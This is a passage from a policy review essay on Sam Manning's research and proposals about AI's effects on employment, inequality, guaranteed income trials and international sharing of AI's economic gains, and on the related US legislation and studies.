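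*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) studied the summer of 2026, when new graduates were looking for work and AI use was widespread. It found no significant rise in their unemployment relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the rise was still not significant. This need not contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a café is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation without being unemployed.

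*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, November 2026) describes an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend implied. The researchers say interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) measured how closely each listed company's share price moved with weekly use of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It then compared this exposure with 34.8 million job postings. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and exposure to AI use in general did not predict it once exposure to agents was taken into account. If this holds up, older studies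 may have measured the wrong kind of AI. But a share price reflects everything investors associate with agents, including a company's future sales, so some of these companies may have cut hiring for reasons other than agents doing the work.

Hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI appears to have slowed, and AI is probably part of the reason, though nobody has established how large a part. The slowdown matters for policy because most help for workers starts with a layoff, and these young people haven't been laid off.

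### What Manning asked the government to do

*Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* (Manning, 2025) is a response to the US government's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. It was submitted in March 2025, before most of this evidence existed, and proposes tracking AI's effects on the labor market and building worker support that can expand if those effects are bad.

To monitor AI's effects, Manning wanted the Office of Management and Budget to approve a pending request to add AI questions to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which reaches tens of thousands of firms every two weeks. The survey had included an earlier set of AI questions from September 2023 to February 2024. He also wanted AI developers to regularly publish anonymized data on how people use their models, including for business, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to report each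 quarter which occupations people move between, not just which industries. A secretary who becomes a bookkeeper at the same hospital changes occupation but not industry, so the move doesn't appear in the industry figures.

The government would also track AI use, hiring and job losses in the occupations that look most vulnerable, partly to check whether the predictions were accurate. Approved researchers would get secure remote access to confidential Census data. At the time, they could wait months for permission and then have to travel to a designated site.

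The Action Plan directed the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a December 2025 follow-up paper from Manning's two institutions, proposed that the Hub link usage data from AI developers with employment data from payroll and hiring companies such as ADP and LinkedIn. It also proposed that the Hub add questions about AI to the Current Population Survey. A small committee of economists would then publish regular forecasts. Linking the data is the most valuable of these ideas because most of the studies above assign exposure by occupation, so they treat an accountant whose firm has never used AI the same as one whose firm uses it all day.

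The support proposals are less developed. Manning wanted public-private partnerships to give more workers access to AI tools, and he wanted schools to teach AI literacy. He also proposed a group of officials, business leaders and academics to plan for several scenarios, choose indicators for telling which one was happening, and prepare a response to each.

The main proposal is an "automation adjustment assistance" program for affected workers in high-risk occupations. The program could expand as data on automation and job changes came in. Manning suggested modeling it partly on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers whose jobs were affected by trade. The submission cites evaluations of that program but doesn't specify which features an AI version should copy.

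A weakness of the analogy is that tying aid to a cause requires someone to identify the cause, and economists with millions of payroll records still can't say how much of the change in hiring is due to AI. Basing aid on occupation would avoid that question but bring back the problem of cut-offs. For example, the definition in Manning and Aguirre's index would cover office clerks but not interpreters. Neither approach would help graduates who were never hired.

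In January 2026 Manning put more weight on general support. Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* quotes Manning supporting more generous and longer-lasting unemployment insurance, along with career coaches who would work out whether each person needs, for example, to improve their English, move to a different city, or learn to use AI.

### Six bills in Congress

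In GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2026), Suchet Mittal and Manning found six bills, introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on work. The bills would mostly improve data collection and support training through pilots, grants and tax credits for employers.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is the simplest example of the first. According to ESG Dive, it would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the totals. Mittal and Manning doubt that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Employers may also misreport, since, as the Brookings review points out, blaming AI for layoffs makes a chief executive look better than admitting to having hired too many people. Under a reporting requirement, companies that fear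 bad publicity might instead understate AI's role. Even an accurate count of layoffs would miss a slowdown in hiring.

They doubt that training can help workers quickly enough. A pilot that helps a few hundred people takes years to run and evaluate, and may be no use if job losses arrive faster than in past technological shifts. They say a fuller response would include stronger unemployment insurance, policies that adjust as AI's effects grow, and plans for scenarios in which AI drastically transforms the labor market. The Economy of the Future Commission Act comes closest to the first, but it would create a commission to make recommendations. JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data as Washington Scrambles* reported in May 2026 that Senator Ron Wyden's separate proposal to overhaul unemployment insurance had stalled in committee.

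Progress has been slow. By late July 2026, a Senate subcommittee had held a hearing on one of the six bills, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which is still an early stage in the legislative process. The witnesses' advice, as reported by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), resembled Manning's. One asked for common definitions, and another wanted businesses' survey answers linked to data on their actual hiring and wages.

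### Two or three years, or several decades?

Manning's statements about timing seem to conflict. The March 2025 submission cites AI developers who expected agents capable of replacing cognitive workers within two to three years (by early 2027 or 2028), and says policymakers should expect "profound impacts" if that happens. In January 2026, Manning told Route Fifty that full integration of such technologies takes "on the order of multiple decades" because institutions change slowly and people need time to learn when a new tool is reliable.

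The first statement is a prediction, made by others, about what AI will be able to do, while the second is about how long the economy takes to get the full benefit. AI could be able to do most office work in 2028 while many offices still run much as they did in 2020.

The speed of displacement makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that AI eventually displaced all 6.1 million workers in Manning and Aguirre's vulnerable group. If this took 30 years, it would displace about 200,000 people a year, on top of the roughly 1.1 million a year who have recently lost long-held jobs. Ordinary programs could probably cope with that. If it took three years, it would displace about 2 million a year, bringing the annual total to nearly three times the recent level.

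Even if adoption is slow, an employer can stop hiring junior staff as soon as it expects to need fewer of them, before it has redesigned the whole business. The harm to some workers could therefore come decades before the full gains in productivity, and the hiring data are at least consistent with this. The historical pattern may also be a poor guide to AI agents, which could do some of the reorganizing that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies. Manning's two statements are consistent as long as readers don't take "decades" to mean the time available to prepare.

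### Act sooner, or do less?

People who want faster action can use the uncertainty to argue for it. If nobody can tell which layoffs AI caused, the best program is one that pays people who lose their jobs whatever the reason. Unemployment insurance already does this, and it would be just as useful in an ordinary recession. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from the workers' rights group NELP, argues for reforming unemployment insurance thoroughly now instead of adding a new program on top. NELP points to the pandemic, when lawmakers created a patchwork of emergency programs because they hadn't fixed the existing system.

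Others want the government to go beyond insurance. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants it to maintain full employment by using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, Irwin and Brown report. That would help graduates who haven't been hired, whom layoff-based aid misses. But it would cost far more than insurance and couldn't start until AI's gains had produced the revenue.

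The case for doing less begins with the record of past warnings. Massenkoff and McCrory recall that one well-known study identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but most of those jobs had kept growing a decade later. The Brookings review calls claims of harm to particular groups premature, and notes that the mix of occupations has changed about as fast since ChatGPT as it did in the early years of commercial computing and the internet. A retraining program built now might also teach skills that the next model makes obsolete. On this view, the government should collect data, keep the economy healthy and wait, because it will know much more in two years.

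Waiting is reasonable for retraining, where guessing wrong is expensive, but not for unemployment insurance, which takes years to reform and is needed most when there is no time to reform it. Manning is between the two camps but has moved toward the first, calling for stronger unemployment insurance in both the Route Fifty interview and the brief with Mittal. In the 2025 submission, the special program for AI-displaced workers is the hardest proposal to defend, and the monitoring proposals are the easiest because even people who would otherwise do very little have reason to want them.

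## Sharing the gains: inequality, cash and other countries

Unemployment insurance and retraining help people who lose their jobs, but they don't determine who gets the extra income that AI produces. AI could widen the gaps between workers, shift income from workers to the owners of capital (such as company shares, software and data centers), or benefit rich countries more than poor ones. These problems need different remedies, because teaching a cleaner to use AI tools won't help much if most of the gains go to shareholders, and people in Ethiopia wouldn't receive a dividend paid to Americans.

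### Smaller gaps within jobs, larger gaps between them

Manning's 2024 Brookings essay, *AI's impact on income inequality in the US*, begins with studies of lawyers, software engineers, management consultants, customer service agents and people doing professional writing, in which the least skilled or least experienced workers gained the most from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, for example, found that an AI assistant raised customer service agents' productivity by 14% on average, and by much more for novices. David Autor, an economist at MIT, sees such results as a sign that AI could raise middle-class wages. That would reverse a long trend, since economists attribute 50–70% of the growth in US wage inequality over the previous 40 years to automation.

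Manning accepts these findings but warns against applying them to the whole economy, because most of the studies covered people who were already fairly well paid. Customer service agents, at about the 20th percentile of US incomes, were the exception.

Suppose a junior lawyer earns $80,000, a senior lawyer $160,000 and a cleaner $30,000. AI raises the junior lawyer's output by 30% and the senior's by 10%, and their pay rises by the same percentages. They now earn $104,000 and $176,000, so the senior earns 1.7 times as much as the junior instead of twice as much. But the lawyers' average pay has risen from 4 to 4.7 times the cleaner's.

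Manning expected the early gains to go mainly to well-paid workers because exposure to AI peaks in jobs that pay around $90,000 a year. Another reason is that people use AI through chatbots and other software, which suit those who already work at a computer.

This argument is weak where it links exposure to AI with higher pay, because companies may be keenest to automate the most expensive work. In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) modeled this choice and found that the savings from automating high-wage tasks lead to much more adoption. Some well-paid workers could then lose income, which would narrow the wage gap. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) also cite research suggesting that AI might help less-educated workers most. Manning's near-term prediction is plausible, but it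 depends on AI making well-paid workers more productive rather than replacing them.

### From wages to capital

Manning argues that the benefit to novices could turn into a risk as AI improves. At first, AI helps customer service agents answer questions. Later it answers most of them itself, and the remaining agents supervise it and handle unusual cases. The company then needs fewer people unless demand grows enough, and Manning doubts that it will give the supervising jobs to its least experienced staff. Skills that AI can supply also become less scarce, so employers pay a smaller premium for them.

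Manning's example was Klarna, a Swedish financial technology company. About a year after laying off 700 employees, Klarna reported that its AI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. This is weak evidence, because it is a company's account of its own technology and the matching numbers don't show that AI took over those jobs. Later payroll records are better evidence. They show that employment fell for young workers in jobs exposed to AI but not for experienced ones, though how much AI contributed is disputed.

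Manning's larger claim is about labor's share of income, the part people receive as pay for work rather than as profits, interest or rent. Suppose a call center earns $10 million a year and pays $6 million in wages, a labor share of 60%. AI takes over half the work at a cost of $1 million, and wages fall to $3 million. If the price of the service stays the same, labor's share falls to 30%. If competition forces the company to pass on its $2 million saving to customers, the share falls only to 37.5%, and customers have $2 million to spend on other things, which can create work elsewhere.

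The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, relies on this effect in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (2026), which challenges Manning's essay, among others. ITIF expects lower prices to create jobs that offset those lost, and lists work it thinks robots won't take over, such as plumbing, nursing and teaching kindergarten.

Manning already allows for this by predicting job losses only where demand doesn't grow enough. The disagreement is about how much work people will still do better or more cheaply than machines. Manning points out that leading AI developers want to build systems that can do all cognitive work, including tasks nobody has invented yet. If they succeed, extra spending might create few jobs for people, or displaced office workers might have to move into the remaining manual jobs, holding down pay there. AI researchers in a 2023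 survey that Manning cites gave a 10% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2037.

Labor's share does seem to be falling. According to *AI, work and the next downturn* (2026), a personal website partly written by an AI model, the labor share index for US businesses fell by 3.3 points in a year, to its lowest level since records began in 1947. This is what we would expect if Manning is right, but profits can also outgrow wages for reasons unrelated to AI.

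Dynan and colleagues' scenarios show how much depends on how the gains are split. In the mildest, AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point and all incomes rise in proportion. In the harshest, it raises productivity growth by a full point, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. The economy grows faster in the harshest scenario, so a government that watched only growth would think things were going well. Dynan and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is.

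In his essay, Manning recommends teaching more people to use AI, helping displaced workers retrain and find new jobs, and strengthening safety nets. These measures suit an economy where wages are unequal. They would help much less if income moved from wages to capital, because none of them gives workers a share of what capital earns.

### The guaranteed income trial

One way to share capital income is to tax it and pay people cash. Manning worked on a large US trial of cash payments. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues thank Manning, who isn't a co-author, and several others for support through their work at OpenResearch.

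The trial ran from 2020 to 2023, according to The 19th (2024). Two nonprofits paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people in two states, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. Recipients could spend the money on anything and kept getting it no matter how much they earned. To qualify, people had to be between 21 and 40, with a household income of at most three times the federal poverty level. Their average household income in 2019 was about $29,900, so $1,000 a month raised it by about 40%. The US Administration for Children and Families (ACF) reports that 58% of participants had jobs and 57% were parents.

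People who got $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. The share of recipients working or looking for work was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Such income rose in both groups over the three years, but recipients' rose less than it otherwise would have.

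Households' other income fell by about 29 cents for every dollar of cash. The $1,000 group received $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, so its households were still about $8,100 a year better off.

Vivalt and colleagues found that cash payments brought no improvement in the quality of people's jobs and no significant increase in degrees or new businesses, though younger recipients may have pursued more education. Supporters of cash payments often hope that the extra security will lead to such gains. Recipients used most of the freed time for leisure, which has value to them but doesn't raise future earnings. They spent most of the money, mainly on services and short-lived goods, and saved little.

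Recipients had less stress and better mental health in the first year, but these improvements faded in the second and third, as did a rise in general well-being. More recipients reported disabilities that limited their work. Vivalt and colleagues suggest this may be because recipients were getting more medical care.

Other trials have found less effect on work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute review, covers 30 randomized trials with published employment results. On average, cash raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points. But the 122 pilots in the full review paid about $12,000 per recipient, compared with $36,000 in the OpenResearch trial, so the OpenResearch result deserves more weight than the average for large payments that last several years.

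### Cash when jobs are scarce

The trial was partly a response to AI. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, believed some form of basic income might become necessary as AI replaced workers.

Manning does not appear to have drawn this link himself. He doesn't mention the trial in the 2024 essay, the March 2025 submission to the government, or the podcast interview *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024).

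The trial shows that most people keep working when they receive $1,000 a month, and that their households keep most of the benefit. It is weaker evidence about permanent payments to everyone. People who know the money will stop after three years have good reason to keep their jobs. A thousand recipients are also too few to push up rents, prices or wages, as a national program might.

The trial also didn't have to raise its money through taxes. Paying the same $1,000 a month to 250 million adults would cost $3 trillion a year. Korinek and Lockwood point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that rich countries get most of their tax revenue from labor income. If AI replaced much of that labor, governments would lose revenue just as more people needed help, so they would have to tax something else or own capital themselves.

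Jobs were also available during the trial, so recipients could choose how much to work. If AI had removed most jobs, it would matter much less that cash slightly reduced how much people worked, which would weaken one of the main arguments against cash. But the $1,000 a month supplemented other income, and someone with no prospect of work would need far more. The trial also enrolled nobody over 40, so it offers little guidance on a 60-year-old secretary who loses her job.

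### Sharing AI's gains between countries

Even a generous national program would leave out most of the world. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Manning is one of the paper's three lead authors.

One reason to share AI's gains is that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could make it harder for their countries to develop. Many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labor, which is worth less if machines can do the work.

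Another is what Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. For example, a country that ran its hospitals on foreign AI would have little say over how the AI worked and could lose access to it.

Countries that lead in AI, mainly the United States and China, may also have selfish reasons to share. They could gain allies and customers, or offer benefits to countries that agree to follow safety standards. One precedent is the US "Atoms for Peace" program, which promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the dangers. Sharing might also give other countries less reason to race to build their own powerful AI. But it could backfire if a country that gets help catching up decides the race is now worth entering.

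Dennis and colleagues divide the options by what the recipients would get:

| What countries would receive | Examples | What it requires | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, training for engineers, data | Several of these at once, plus electricity and internet access | Advanced chips are scarce, and others could use them to build dangerous systems |
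| Access to existing AI | Subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries, free models | Internet access, suitable devices and skills | Misuse, and customers in rich countries finding ways to pay the lower price |
| Money | Foreign aid, cash payments, a global fund, company shares | Large profits from AI, and a fair way to distribute them | Companies and governments have little incentive to give the money away |

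Resources are hard to share because each depends on the others. Chips are of little use without engineers, for example, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

Access to AI costs less to provide, but many people still can't afford it. In January 2025, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription would have cost at least 20% of the average income in low-income countries. The cost of using AI was falling fast, but lower prices don't help the third of the world's population without reliable internet.

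Money is the most flexible way to share the gains, since recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. Governments could tax AI profits and give more foreign aid. A group of governments could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. The shares would probably rise in value as AI caused more disruption, so they would act as a kind of insurance.

Companies could share profits too. Under a 2019 proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI developers would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. The promise costs little while such profits are unlikely, but a company would have strong reasons to escape it once the profits arrived. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, and Dennis and colleagues cite press reports that it later planned to drop the cap.

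### Security, cost and political will

Dennis and colleagues concede a good deal to the objections to benefit sharing. One objection is that markets might spread AI without any special effort. People in more than 150 countries, for example, had downloaded Meta's free Llama 2 model. They reply that using AI heavily can still be expensive. Moderate use of one leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Falling prices weaken that reply, but the objection applies mainly to access, because a free model doesn't give anyone a share of the profits from AI.

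The security objection is that sharing AI could help people misuse it, for instance to develop biological weapons, or could bring more competitors into a race in which developers skimp on safety. The authors accept that these harms could outweigh the benefits of some schemes. They suggest letting people use powerful models over the internet without handing over the models, so that developers can limit how they are used. Companies that rent out computing power could also check whether customers are training dangerous systems.

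But these controls increase the risk of coercion, because a country that can cut off access for safety reasons can also threaten to do so to get its way on trade or foreign policy. The authors want recipient countries to help design any scheme, and the countries and companies that control AI to give credible assurances. They don't explain what would stop a powerful country from breaking its word, so they leave this objection largely unanswered.

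Lack of political will may be the biggest obstacle to sharing AI's gains with other countries. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. The United States also restricts exports of advanced AI chips. AI developers, whose training runs may cost $1 billion by 2027, have little desire to divert money elsewhere.

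Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with cheap and fairly safe measures, such as better internet infrastructure and AI tools for specific problems in health or farming. They also want international forums where poorer countries can say what they want from more ambitious schemes. These are sensible first steps, but better internet access is ordinary development aid. It would help people use AI but would not give their countries a share of AI profits.

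### Redistribute later or "pre-distribute" now?

The benefit-sharing report presents taxes on AI profits, a global fund and public shareholdings as options but doesn't recommend any of them. In Frazier and colleagues' transcript of the December 2024 interview, Manning favored an approach that would "pre-distribute the opportunity to benefit from AI development", so that more people could shape the technology and use it for local needs. He said that if a windfall clause ever came into effect, the world would probably already be very unequal, and that worldwide profit sharing would work only if a few AI companies captured enormous profits.

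Manning's March 2025 proposals to the US government follow the same approach. They include wider access to AI tools and help for displaced workers, but not an AI tax, a public stake in AI companies or a guaranteed income. He does not appear to have endorsed any of those three since.

Spreading skills and access to AI makes sense as long as people can earn a living from their work. At the end of the 2024 essay, Manning describes a future in which machines outperform people at everything. Access to AI wouldn't provide an income for someone whose labor nobody needed, so pre-distribution would then have to mean giving people capital. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* describes two ways governments could do this. They could give people assets of their own, such as shares in AI companies, or hold the assets in a public fund.

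A modest version of the second idea has entered US politics. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes a framework linked to President Trump and OpenAI, in which AI companies would voluntarily donate shares to the federal government to start a public wealth fund. Some industry sources expected stakes of 1% to 5%.

If the companies were worth $5 trillion in total, a 5% stake would be worth $250 billion, or $1,000 for each of 250 million adults, which is what the OpenResearch trial paid each recipient in a single month. A fund of that size couldn't replace wages, but it would grow if AI companies captured much of the economy's income. The public would already own its share by then, which would partly address Manning's concern about acting only after inequality has become extreme.
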